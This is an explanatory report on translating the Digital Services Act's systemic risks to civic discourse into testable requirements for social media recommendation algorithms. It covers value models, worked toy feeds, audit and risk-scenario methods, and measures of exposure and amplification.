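# Turning the Digital Services Act's systemic risks into requirements for recommendation algorithms

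## What the Act requires and how a feed is ranked

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a European Union regulation for online services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The EU adopted it in October 2022, and its strictest duties first applied to some of the largest services in August 2023. The largest services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for several kinds of society-wide harm. One of these is harm to civic discourse, roughly public debate. Among the possible causes, the Act singles out recommender systems, which automatically select, suggest or order what a user sees.

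A ranking system orders posts by computing a number for each, so engineers change the order by raising, lowering or capping some number. "Negative effects on civic discourse" describes the state of a society, and the Act contains no rule for turning it into a quantity that a feed could compute. Engineers therefore need a specification, which is a statement, precise enough to test, of what the ranking must optimise, limit or report.

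### The systemic-risk duties

The duties apply to very large platforms, meaning online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of its population, and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. The Commission brought the total to 28 on 31 August 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines) includes YouTube (416.6 million monthly users), TikTok (135.9 million) and X (115.1 million), as well as clothing retailers, app stores, pornography sites and Wikipedia. The Act has to apply to all of them, which is probably partly why it contains so little about ranking.

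Article 34(1), in the text that the Council of the EU published, requires each very large platform to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of its service, including its algorithms, or from the way people use it. The platform must do this at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment has to cover four categories:

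- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, media pluralism and the rights of the child;
- "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and on public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being.

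Because the Act covers "foreseeable" effects, a platform must assess them before any damage occurs. The Act specifies "serious" harm for well-being but not for civic discourse, although platforms must weigh every risk by its severity and probability. To judge severity, the Act's recitals (numbered explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties of their own) suggest considering how many people an effect could reach, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The recitals give no figures for any of these.

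The DSA does not define systemic risk but lists categories of it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, contrast this with EU financial law, which defines the term as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. The critics they survey accept that a list is flexible but object that it leaves interpretation open to political pressure and to negotiation by the platforms. These critics also ask whether the risk is supposed to come from the whole platform, one recommender, or the system that delivers advertisements. Hacker and colleagues still judge that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the EU's later AI Act does. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* is blunter about the list's breadth, calling the categories "broad and ambiguous topics" that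 could cover a huge range of policy issues.

Scholars dispute the meaning of "civic discourse", and the recitals do almost nothing to clarify it. Recital 82 gives the whole category one sentence, which restates it and adds "democratic processes". Recital 83, on health and well-being, does identify a possible cause of harm, interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions, so a team working on well-being can start by looking for a design feature such as endless scrolling. For civic discourse, a team first has to decide what would count as damage.

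Article 34(2) lists the factors that a platform must examine as possible influences on these risks. The design of recommender systems and other relevant algorithms comes first, followed by content moderation, the platform's terms and their enforcement, advertising systems and data practices. Platforms must also consider deliberate manipulation, regional and linguistic differences, and the amplification of content that is illegal or breaks their own terms. Much of the political material that people worry about is legal and within those terms. Under Recital 84, platforms should also address lawful information that contributes to a systemic risk, and its amplification by algorithms. The recital does not specify an alternative ranking against which to measure amplification.

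Once a platform has identified a risk, Article 35 requires it to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures tailored to that risk, with particular attention to fundamental rights. The article lists eleven kinds of measure that these "may include, where applicable", so platforms can choose among them. The most relevant to feeds is "testing and adapting their algorithmic systems, including their recommender systems". Recital 88 adds that platforms may need to "correct the criteria used in their recommendations", but does not specify which criteria or in what direction.

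The three adjectives can conflict. Calling a measure effective requires evidence that it reduced the risk. Judging whether it is proportionate means considering the provider's economic capacity and how much the measure restricts users' freedom of expression. A platform that pushed every political post to the bottom of the feed might well reduce hostile political content, but it would do so by burying a lot of lawful speech.

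The one operational number in the recitals concerns moderation. Recital 87 cites the benchmark in a 2016 code of conduct, under which companies process valid notices of illegal hate speech in less than 24 hours. There is no comparable number for ranking. One could be set under Article 35(3), which lets the Commission issue guidelines on particular risks, or Article 45(3), which calls for codes of conduct with key performance indicators, but neither provision specifies a number itself.

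Four other articles make ranking more visible to outsiders. Article 27 obliges platforms to disclose in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some count more than others. Article 38 obliges very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. Article 37 requires an independent auditor to check compliance at least once a year and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Article 40 gives researchers who study systemic risks in the EU access to platform data.

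### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

A platform runs many recommendation algorithms. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) gives the example of YouTube, where the homepage, the search page, autoplay, the suggestions beside a video and the short-video section are separately developed products. The Act's definition of a recommender system covers all of these because it includes any automated system that suggests information, including search results, or determines its order or prominence. A specification therefore has to name the system it applies to. The social media feed is the usual case, and most large feeds work in roughly the same four stages.

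The first stage gathers candidates. No platform can score every existing post each time someone opens the app, so it selects a pool using methods that need less computation. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the system that X, then called Twitter, made public in March 2023. For each request, it assembled about 1,500 posts, around half from accounts the user followed and the rest from elsewhere on the network. A simple statistical model then cut the pool down. A post that doesn't enter the pool can't appear in the feed, even if the later stages would have ranked it highly.

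Next, a large model predicts how this user would react to each remaining candidate. X's 2023 model took in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past behaviour, and produced a probability for each kind of reaction: a like, a reply, a repost, a click on the author's profile, a complaint. Some platforms also predict quantities, such as how many seconds the user will spend on a post.

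These predictions have to become one number before the system can sort by it, and the formula that combines them is the value model. In its simplest form:

score = sum over all reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta, gives this formula for Instagram's feed, but notes that the live version also multiplies some groups of terms together. The predictions come from learned models and can be right or wrong. The weights express how much the company wants a reply compared with a like, which data about users alone cannot settle. Instagram tunes its weights through an automated search in live traffic, against a few headline metrics. The paper names sessions and daily active users as Meta's core measures of whether people visit and keep coming back. If a reaction or a quality of debate has no term in the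 sum and no effect on the headline metrics, nothing in the search protects it.

The last step, re-ranking, reorders posts after the main model has scored them. X's published code lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, as documented in Mintlify's *Scoring and ranking*, so that one account doesn't fill the screen. Twitter's 2023 system also filtered out posts from blocked accounts and posts the user had already seen, according to the company's description quoted in the blog post *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm*.

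Researchers like re-ranking, the last stage, because they can work on it without rebuilding the rest of the pipeline. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) presents a method that trades the platform's original order against the credibility of posts without seeing the original scores, which makes the trade-off somewhat worse than it could be. A more basic limit is that re-ranking can't promote a post that the first stage never fetched. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reordered feeds by the values that posts express, but it worked with posts that had already passed a filter for engagement. It notes that a change earlier in the pipeline could reshape the feed more strongly.

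### A feed of three posts

Suppose a feed ranks three candidate posts using a two-term value model that gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A attacks a rival party, Post B explains a vote in the local council, and Post C is a friend's holiday photo.

| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: attack on a rival party | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.60 |
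| B: explainer on a council vote | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.40 |
| C: holiday photo | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.35 |

The attack ranks first, although the user is less likely to like it than either of the other posts, because it draws replies and the platform decided that a reply is worth ten likes. Nobody at the platform chose to favour attacks on parties when setting that weight.

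The ten-to-one ratio is realistic. X's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, a ratio of 27 to 1. In the weights it published in August 2026, X had cut the reply to 5.0, as Li and Gao report, and the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the like in that release at 0.5 still, which makes ten to one. (Only the ratio affects the order here. Halving both weights halves all three scores.)

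With any reply weight above 5, the order stays A, B, C. Below 5 the photo overtakes the explainer, and below 3.75 it also overtakes the attack. Below about 3.3 the order reverses to C, B, A. The council explainer never comes first at any reply weight, because some other post always beats it on whichever reaction the formula weights more heavily. If the aim is to give people useful information about local politics, adjusting this feed's existing weights will never achieve it, and the formula needs an additional signal.

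Post A's score is one and a half times Post B's, but this doesn't mean that A will get one and a half times the views. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a real example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but their reach could have grown by a smaller or larger factor, depending on the user and the post, because users' reactions feed back into later rankings. Only an experiment on the platform can measure the increase in reach.

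Narayanan also found that the weights were not in the code. Twitter changed them too often to keep them there and had to publish them separately. Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the weights also appeared to be missing from X's next release. The August 2026 release did include them, according to the TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A platform can therefore publish much of its code and still leave out the few weights that rank Post A first.

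### The forms a specification can take

A regulator, or a platform writing its own mitigation measure, could intervene in this feed in several ways that guarantee different things.

The most direct change is to add a term to the objective. The platform predicts something else about each post, such as whether it is hostile or whether the user would later call it informative, and adds that prediction to the sum with a positive or negative weight. This is technically easy once a model can make the prediction. Chen and colleagues explain that on Instagram, adding a term is a configuration change that takes effect in hours and can be reversed as quickly. But the term's effect on the ranking depends on the other terms' weights. In the toy feed, a penalty of a little over 0.20 on Post A would put the explainer first. If the platform then raised the reply weight from 10 to 20, the gap between the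 two posts would grow to 0.50 and the same penalty would no longer be enough. Instagram tunes its weights jointly, so this kind of drift is to be expected, and a rule that fixed only one weight would not guarantee the resulting ranking.

A constraint holds regardless of the other terms. It could cap the number of posts of a certain kind among the first ten, or bar such posts from first place, and let the value model order everything else. A milder version is a gate, which lowers a post's score unless the post meets a condition. Li and Gao compared the gate with re-weighting in a simulation of X's 2023 system, built on posts about the 2024 US election. Their gate lowered a post's score if the model predicted too few replies and quotes, which they treat as signs of thought. It narrowed the gap in exposure between links to low-credibility and high-credibility sources. Of 2,083 alternative sets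 of weights, 74.3% widened that gap, and none narrowed it by even 80% as much as the gate did.

That is decent evidence that the form of a rule matters, though no real users took part. It also shows that much depends on which harm is chosen. The gate would not affect Post A, which has the highest predicted reply rate of the three, so a condition that works against dubious links could leave a hostile argument at the same place in the feed.

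A specification can also govern the input signals. Article 38 already does this in a small way by requiring an option that works without profiling. A stricter rule might forbid a platform to count replies when it ranks political posts. With the reply term removed from the whole toy feed, the scores are 0.25 for the photo, 0.20 for the explainer and 0.10 for the attack. An inspector could verify such a rule by reading the configuration, but it would not guarantee what people end up seeing. Facebook's experience suggests that signals can matter a good deal. It once weighted emoji reactions, including the angry face, at five times a like. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and users received less problematic content after Facebook reversed it, as Meßmer and Degeling recount from press reports.

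The fourth form sets a threshold for a reported metric and doesn't specify the formula. A platform might have to keep the prevalence of some kind of content (its share of all views) below a stated percentage, by any method it chose. This suits a regulator who doesn't want to design feeds, and it resembles the performance indicators that the Act expects codes of conduct to include. It requires a definition of the content that different people can apply consistently, a sound way to sample views, and a justification for the percentage.

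Finally, a specification can prescribe a test procedure. Before a ranking change goes live, the platform would have to run a randomised experiment of a given length, compare the new feed with a named alternative, and record certain outcomes. Instagram already evaluates every new term in a live randomised experiment for its own purposes, so much of what the procedure needs exists. The Act already requires an assessment before critical launches, and platforms must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request. The recitals count data from algorithm tests among those documents. The procedure would also have to state which result stops a launch. Otherwise a platform could run the experiment, find that the new feed made things worse, and launch it anyway.

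## Turning civic discourse into a harm that can be tested

Since the first risk reports came out in November 2024, platforms, campaigners and regulators have all described what they think damages civic discourse. Their accounts conflict so much that a change to a feed can be a remedy under one and a harm under another.

### Conflicting readings of civic discourse

Platforms mostly interpret risks to civic discourse as false information and election interference. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, drew on the published risk reports of 25 very large platforms for its second annual report on systemic risks. Many of the companies assessed civic discourse in terms of disinformation (falsehoods spread to deceive or for gain) and misinformation (falsehoods shared without harmful intent), though their definitions varied. X's report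 lists false information, voter intimidation or suppression, and "hateful entities". The Board's overview also lists wrong voting dates, unfounded claims of fraud, attacks on public figures and covert foreign campaigns. Almost all of these risks involve someone outside the company abusing the service.

Two campaign groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), read the same words much more broadly. In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), they treat civic discourse as something a democracy needs all year round. Damage then includes the marginalisation of minority voices, unequal amplification of political actors, wrongful restrictions on political speech, and chilling effects, where people keep quiet because they fear the reaction. (How much room a minority view should get depends on what public debate is for, and democratic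 theorists disagree about that.)

The two groups graded the risk reports that platforms published in November 2025 on a five-point scale. Meta and LinkedIn got "weak", the second-lowest grade, for the breadth of their analysis of civic discourse, and Google got "limited", the middle one. LinkedIn had largely concluded that its professional focus keeps the risk down. Both groups favour the broader reading, and they assessed only the reports. The grades are therefore good evidence of what the companies left out of their reports, but not of what their feeds do.

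The Board took a narrower view in July 2026. It wrote that civic discourse is "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes debate "unpleasant or adversarial", and that tolerating lawful but controversial statements is part of civic discourse. This is hard to reconcile with the position of the two campaign groups, which count incivility and the amplification of conflict among the risks that platforms largely overlooked in the first round of reports. Reich and Calabrese (2025) analysed that round for the groups in *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures*. The Board also wrote that nothing in its report is guidance on complying with the Act, so a platform that relied on its narrower view would do so at its own risk.

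EFCSN's *Elections, health, scams* (2026), a post by the European association of fact-checking organisations, instead presents the Board's report as showing that disinformation is "a recurring systemic risk".

These differences matter when someone has to rank Post A, the attack on a rival party in the toy feed. If the harm is misinformation, the post is a problem only if it contains a falsehood. If the harm is a loss of pluralism, an accurate attack could still do damage, because the feed might show one party's attacks far more often than another's, or because the people under attack might stop posting. In the Board's view, hostility alone does not make the post a risk.

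Suppose the platform lowers the score of every political post, including both the attack and the council explainer, Post B. Users would probably see fewer political falsehoods, so the misinformation risk would fall. But some civil society groups told the Board that restricting the visibility of political content is itself a risk to civic discourse, since freedom of expression includes being seen.

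In *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Rachel Griffin argues that the consensus around the misinformation reading came from years of work by people in politics, the media, universities and civil society, rather than from the text of the law. Articles 34 and 35 never mention disinformation, and the recitals mention it only as an example. The Commission later reinforced this reading with guidelines on elections and, in February 2025, by making an existing code on disinformation the Act's first official code of conduct. Researchers still disagree about how common false information is online, whether it changes what people think or do, and what fact-checking achieves. So even the most widely accepted reading lacks an agreed way to measure the harm.

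### From a broad concept to a number

Political scientists have had the same trouble with "democracy" and have a standard way of breaking down such concepts. In *Measurement Validity* (2001), Robert Adcock and David Collier distinguish four levels. The examples in this table are invented.

| Level | Example for civic discourse |
| --- | --- |
| Broad concept | Everything people might mean by healthy public debate |
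| Defined concept | Women in local politics can post about it without abuse driving them out |
| Indicator | The number of political posts they publish |
| Score | One councillor published six in May and four in June |

An indicator is an observable quantity that stands for something nobody can observe directly. Adcock and Collier call a measurement valid when its scores meaningfully capture the ideas in the defined concept. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this approach to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that many harms from automated systems arise because designers treat a convenient quantity as if it were the thing they care about. One of their examples is an American healthcare system that used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the system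 underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

Something can go wrong at every step down the table. When a platform moves from the broad concept to a definition, it may leave out most of what people care about. Adcock and Collier treat disputes over definitions as separate from measurement validity, because better data cannot settle which definition to use. Jacobs and Wallach treat them as part of validity, and ask whoever does the measuring to acknowledge that the meaning is contested and say which definition they have chosen. Under either approach, a perfect count of false claims about polling dates would not address a critic's concern about minority voices.

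An indicator can also track the wrong thing. People who worry about political polarisation often measure how much like-minded content users see, on the assumption that seeing few opposing views polarises them. But Meßmer and Degeling point to research suggesting that exposure to opposing views may itself drive polarisation. If so, a platform could improve its score by showing users more opposing views and make polarisation worse.

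The scores usually come from a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories. When the content being measured is rare, even small error rates can badly distort the results. Suppose that 1% of a million replies are abusive, and that a classifier catches 90% of the abusive ones while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 9,000 abusive replies and 19,800 harmless ones, which makes abuse look almost three times as common as it is. If the true rate then halves to 0.5%, the total number of flags drops from 28,800 to 24,400, a fall of only 15%. To correct for this, an auditor needs both error rates as well as the flagged share.

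Finally, a measure can stop working once a platform has a reason to improve the number. Meßmer and Degeling give the example of a platform that bans certain hashtags to reduce self-harm content. A follow-up study that counts those hashtags would find a decline, but users might just have moved to other hashtags. This is a serious problem for any indicator that a regulator writes into a rule, because the rule creates the incentive to improve the number.

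### Writing a risk scenario

Defining the harm is the hardest step for civic discourse, and Meßmer and Degeling designed their audit method mainly around this step. They break a legal category into risk scenarios, which are testable descriptions of who suffers a harm, what the harm is, which part of the platform contributes to it, and what wider effect it has. The four steps of their process are to plan, define scenarios, measure and evaluate.

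In the planning step, the auditors choose one platform and find out what the company optimises for, who uses the service, what kind of media it carries and which separate products it contains. They also decide who should take part in the audit. Meßmer and Degeling want every audit to include users, civil society groups and outside researchers, and they ask auditors to consider people who never use the platform but may still be harmed by it.

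Each scenario then has five parts. In one example, the affected party is a TikTok user, and the relevant characteristic is that the user is in their early twenties and going through a personal crisis. The harm is excessive exposure to videos that describe or show self-harm. The platform component is the recommender behind the "For You" feed, and the wider effect is a worse mental health crisis among young adults.

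One legal category can produce dozens of scenarios, so the auditors have to prioritise. Risk managers often multiply a severity score by a probability score. Meßmer and Degeling reject this method because they think nobody can objectively determine the probability of such harms, and that scoring damage to someone's self-esteem is subjective and borders on the cynical. They sort scenarios into "high" and "normal" priority instead. In one scenario, a young adult takes a poisonous fake medicine after the recommender has spread claims about it. This is high priority even if very few people do so, because the harm is irreversible. Advertisements that make users feel bad about their bodies are normal priority because other media carry them too, but they could become high priority on a fashion platform.

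The same template works for civic discourse. Companies and civil society groups told the Board that women politicians receive a disproportionate share of hateful comments, and that people who suffer such abuse may censor themselves or leave the platform. The Board put this under gender-based violence, although some of the groups had also said that it weakens women's participation in democracy. As a civic-discourse scenario, it could look like this:

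| Part of the scenario | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Affected party | Women who hold or seek local office |
| Characteristic | They run their own accounts and have no staff to screen replies |
| Harm | Abusive replies lead them to post less about politics |
| Platform component | The home feed's value model, which rewards predicted replies |
| Wider effect | Voters hear from fewer women on local questions |

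The value model counts predicted replies, so it would favour showing a councillor's post to people who are likely to reply, some of them because they are hostile. This suggests the hypothesis that if the feed ignores predicted replies when it decides who sees these women's posts, but still shows the posts to as many people, the women will receive fewer abusive replies per thousand views and publish more political posts over the next eight weeks.

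The posts have to reach as many people as before. Removing the reply term would lower their scores, so fewer people would see them, and a councillor who noticed the drop might post less for that reason alone. The platform would therefore have to add a compensating amount to each score, so that the average number of views stayed the same and only the audience changed. It would then apply the new rule to a randomly chosen half of the women and leave the rest as they were. Running the same experiment on men from the same parties would show whether the effect is specific to women.

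"Abusive" needs a definition too. It could cover threats, sexual insults and slurs, and exclude harsh criticism of how a councillor voted. Without that exclusion, the test would count ordinary political opposition as harm and go against the Board's warning about adversarial debate.

Even with the platform's full cooperation, the test might be inconclusive. Suppose 400 women take part, 200 in each group, and publish an average of 10 political posts over the eight weeks, with a standard deviation of 8. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 8 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.8 posts. With the usual conventions (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect is about 2.8 × 0.8, or 2.2 posts. The test would probably detect the effect if abuse suppressed a quarter of these women's political posts. It would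 probably miss a suppression of a tenth, so a null result should not count as proof that the feed does no harm.

A count of posts would also miss a councillor who keeps posting but avoids the subjects that attract abuse, and it would wrongly include one who posted less because she was busy or had moved to another service. Asking the women whether they had held anything back would help with both problems.

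Outsiders can't run this experiment, because they can't change the ranking. Meßmer and Degeling suggest listing the possible measurements and ordering them by how much of the scenario each can detect and how difficult it is. For their TikTok scenario, they consider a survey of 1,000 regular users and automated accounts that pose as users aged 18 to 25 and scroll for an hour a day. The automated accounts can show how quickly the feed reacts to an interest in depression but little about the effect on a real person, while the survey can show more about that effect but little about how the feed reacts. In the councillors' case, automated accounts that behaved like hostile users could similarly show whether the feed sends them more posts by women politicians, and interviews could show whether the women had gone quiet, but researchers would still have to infer the link between the two.

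In the last step, the auditors compare the results with the scenario and write a report detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work. Later auditors can then check whether a mitigation measure changed the harm itself or only the metric used to track it.

### Severity and likelihood

A confirmed scenario is not necessarily a systemic risk. Degeling returned to this problem with seven co-authors in a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (Katzy-Reinshagen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common structure for the evidence that researchers bring to regulators, with three dimensions of severity and three of likelihood.

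Severity covers scale, scope and remediability. In the councillors' case, scale would be how sharply each woman cuts back on posting. Scope would be how far the effect spreads across parties, regions and languages. Remediability would be whether the platform can undo the damage, for instance whether the women start posting again after the feed changes.

Likelihood covers platform characteristics, historical patterns and contextual factors. A heavy weight on replies would be a platform characteristic. Historical patterns would include earlier episodes in which abuse drove women off the service and any sign that previous countermeasures had failed. An approaching election would be a contextual factor because it exposes more women to more strangers.

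The two results place a risk on a grid with four levels on each side, from "low" to "very high". This is closer to the conventional scoring that Meßmer and Degeling had rejected, but the grid has no numerical boundaries between its levels, so two honest assessors could agree on every fact about the councillors and still rate the risk differently. Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues also don't want any single measurement to decide whether a risk is systemic. They leave that judgement to regulators and, if someone contests it, to the courts.

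The framework is more useful for showing which evidence is missing. For example, a researcher who has shown that women receive more abuse can see that nothing is yet known about whether the effect is reversible. But the framework is less finished than the grid suggests. The case study, on whether ranking systems amplify some political content more than the rest, develops indicators for severity but not for likelihood. The glossary defines scale as the intensity of an impact regardless of how many people it affects, but the overview of the framework defines it as how "widespread or intensive" the effect is. An assessor using the overview would therefore count a widespread effect under both scale and scope. The report also lists the same three metrics for the growth of political accounts as for the previous indicator, and none of them measures growth. These are small errors in a careful report,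 but they show how easily even specialists can write measures that don't match their definitions.

### A decision tree for fundamental rights

In *Click, Branch, Audit*, Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) developed a more prescriptive tool, a set of branching questions that runs in a web browser and produces a record for auditors. They built it for the neighbouring risk category, negative effects on fundamental rights.

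The tool has eight steps. The assessor first confirms that the DSA applies, describes the context, divides the platform into subsystems and lists the people each subsystem affects. The next two steps identify and assess the risks, and the last two produce a written report and a diagram that links subsystems to rights. The assessor must say which part of the platform affects whom, much as in a risk scenario. Sekwenz and colleagues define vulnerability as a situation people can be in because they depend on a platform with more power than they have, not as a fixed trait of certain groups. A councillor who needs the platform to reach voters would be vulnerable under that definition.

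The tool adds a legal test. For each right, the assessor decides whether a subsystem interferes with it and, if so, whether the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. The assessor rates the interference for severity, scope, duration and reversibility, and separately rates its practical effects on well-being and finances. The report also separates the seriousness of a risk from the strength of the evidence for it, a distinction that a single "high" or "medium" label would hide.

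Sekwenz and colleagues tried out the design in three expert workshops, with 4, 11 and 20 participants. The first included some of the paper's authors and produced 52 comments, of which about 45% suggested improvements and about a quarter approved of the tool as it was. In response to feedback, the team cut the number of subsystem layers from six to four and added examples. The workshops are reasonable evidence that specialists can follow the questions, but not that different users will reach the same answers.

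The team's other test bears on that only weakly. They wrote two cases, including one in which X users target a young female candidate in an Austrian election with AI-generated nude images. They then had a language model go through the tool in the roles of several institutions, including the Commission, a campaign group, an auditor and a platform's compliance team. The model rated discrimination 5 ("extreme") as the campaign group, 3 ("moderate") as the Commission and 2 ("minimal") as the compliance team. It also rated financial loss higher as the compliance team than as the auditor, possibly because it was counting the platform's losses instead of the users'. Sekwenz and colleagues are clear that these answers are synthetic and not empirical evidence. The answers may reflect little more than the model's stereotypes of each institution. Still, the confusion about financial loss exposed a real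 ambiguity in the question, which is useful to learn before an audit.

Much still depends on the assessor's judgement, including how serious an interference is and whether a less restrictive measure would have worked. The tool also requires assessors to say how resilient each affected group is, and Sekwenz and colleagues accept that this will usually be an assumption. They add that dividing a platform into parts can hide risks that arise from how the parts interact. In the councillors' case, ranking and moderation might each look acceptable alone, even though slow moderation leaves abuse visible while the ranking promotes the post.

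The first four steps would apply to civic discourse with little change. The legal test would apply only in part, because it has to start from a right. A councillor's silence fits easily under freedom of expression. Voters have a right to receive information, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains no measurable standard for how varied a public debate must be, so the definition of the wider effect in the scenario would have to come from another source.

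### Who chooses the harm

All three methods start after someone has chosen which harm to study, and the Act's vague wording leaves that choice open. Some researchers see this as a strength. As Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues summarise their argument, harms on platforms tend to build up gradually and change quickly, so the law should leave room to learn. A definition that demanded causal proof or a numerical threshold would exclude interviews, small experiments and other useful evidence. In the councillors' scenario, for example, a rule that required proof of fewer women in politics would make every study described above irrelevant. Researchers can also draw attention to a neglected harm, since their findings can give the Commission a reason to investigate.

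The common objection that vague wording gives platforms and the Commission too much discretion also has support in European law, which requires restrictions on speech to have a clear legal basis. A platform that cannot tell what the law requires may suppress more lawful speech than necessary.

Vagueness also lets a company choose harms that are convenient for it. If the danger to civic discourse comes from foreign agents and liars, the company can respond by removing accounts and leave its value model alone. *From First to Second Iteration* found that the platforms it covers blamed "bad actors" for most risks and rarely examined their own ranking or their drive for engagement as a main cause. They may not have chosen this reading for its convenience. The Commission's own early guidance was about disinformation and elections, and a cautious compliance department would have reached the same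 reading by following it. Either way, a report that treats ranking as neutral gives nobody a reason to change it.

Griffin goes further, arguing that no method can produce a value-free definition of civic discourse. A risk is always a risk to some interest or objective, so anyone who turns Article 34 into a procedure is making political choices about how platforms should work. Much of the power lies in setting the agenda, including deciding what never gets discussed, and organisations with more money and recognised expertise are better placed to do this. Public officials also try to influence these choices. When the war in Gaza began, Thierry Breton, then EU commissioner for the internal market, publicly pressed platforms to remove more disinformation and content related to Hamas. Civil society groups objected that this encouraged companies to suppress politically unwelcome speech.

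The methods can still test whether abusive replies fall when the feed ignores predicted replies. That is a factual question, and people who disagree about politics could accept the same answer. Griffin's argument applies to the earlier choice to study councillors' silence rather than, say, false claims about a council's budget.

At present, the platform makes that choice first, when it assesses its own risks. Under Recital 90, it should involve users, affected groups, independent experts and civil society "where appropriate". EPD complains that companies do not name the people they consult or explain what the consultation changed. In the reports from November 2025, EPD and Liberties found no traceable evidence that outside advice had changed any mitigation measure.

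Meßmer and Degeling propose that companies publish the scenarios they tested, along with their hypotheses and metrics. If companies also published the scenarios they rejected, with reasons, a councillor who had stopped posting could find out whether the platform had considered a case like hers and, if it rejected the case, why.

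## Measuring exposure and amplification

Most complaints about feeds and public debate include a claim about exposure, for example that users see too much of one party or too many hostile posts. Exposure is easier to measure than whether a councillor is staying silent, so it is tempting to put in a rule. But people count it in several ways, and two valid counts of the same feed can support opposite conclusions.

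### Prevalence, reach and repetition

Prevalence counts views:

prevalence = views of that content ÷ all views

Reach counts people instead of views:

reach = users who saw the content at least once ÷ all users active in the period

Suppose 1,000 users each see 100 posts in a week, and 2,000 of those 100,000 views go to abusive posts. Prevalence, the share of views that go to abusive posts, is 2%. If every user sees two abusive posts, reach, the share of users who see at least one, is 100%. If 20 users see only abusive posts and everyone else sees none, reach is 2%. Few people would consider these two cases equal, but a cap on prevalence would treat them the same.

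Measures of exposure and amplification both depend on what counts as a view. If half a second on screen is enough, a post everyone skips counts as much as a video everyone watches to the end. A specification therefore has to set a minimum time on screen or use shares of viewing time instead of views.

The order of posts matters too, especially for mental well-being, where the worry is often that one sad video leads to another. A repetition measure gives the chance that the next video is on the same theme:

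repetition = views on a theme with another on that theme directly after ÷ all views on that theme

If a user watches 200 videos and 20 are about depression, prevalence is 10%. In a random order, about 10% of those 20 would be directly followed by another depression video. If 12 of them are, repetition is 60%, six times what chance would produce. When the chance of another depression video following is the same at every step, the average unbroken run is 1 ÷ (1 − repetition), so this user sees depression videos in runs of 2.5 on average, instead of the 1.1 expected in a random order. At a repetition of 90%, the average run would be ten videos, and prevalence could still be 10%.

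A cruder measure divides total appearances by the number of different videos. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Democracy in the feed?* (2025) contains the figures needed to calculate it, from an audit by researchers in Potsdam who ran 268 simulated accounts before Germany's federal election of February 2025. The table covers TikTok and three parties: the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), the Left, and the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD).

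| Party | Different videos shown | Total appearances | Appearances per video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AfD | 229 | 3,181 | 13.9 |
| The Left | 312 | 2,295 | 7.4 |
| SPD | 175 | 1,179 | 6.7 |

The accounts saw fewer different videos from the AfD than from the Left, but each AfD video appeared almost twice as often. These totals don't show whether some accounts got the same video repeatedly or many accounts got it once. Researchers would need the sequence of videos in each feed to tell the difference, which matters for any claim about repetition.

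### Choosing a baseline

None of these measures shows what the ranking contributed. For that, an auditor needs a comparison with some other ranking, the baseline:

amplification ratio = share of views in the ranked feed ÷ share of views in the baseline feed

The measured amplification of a party's posts depends on which feed the platform's ranked feed is compared with. Suppose a party gets 12% of the views in the ranked feed. If a newest-first feed would have given it 8%, the ratio of the two shares is 1.5, and its rivals can complain that the algorithm favours it. If the same ranked feed is instead compared with one that orders posts by popularity, which would have given the party 13%, the ratio is about 0.92, and the party can complain that the algorithm disadvantages it.

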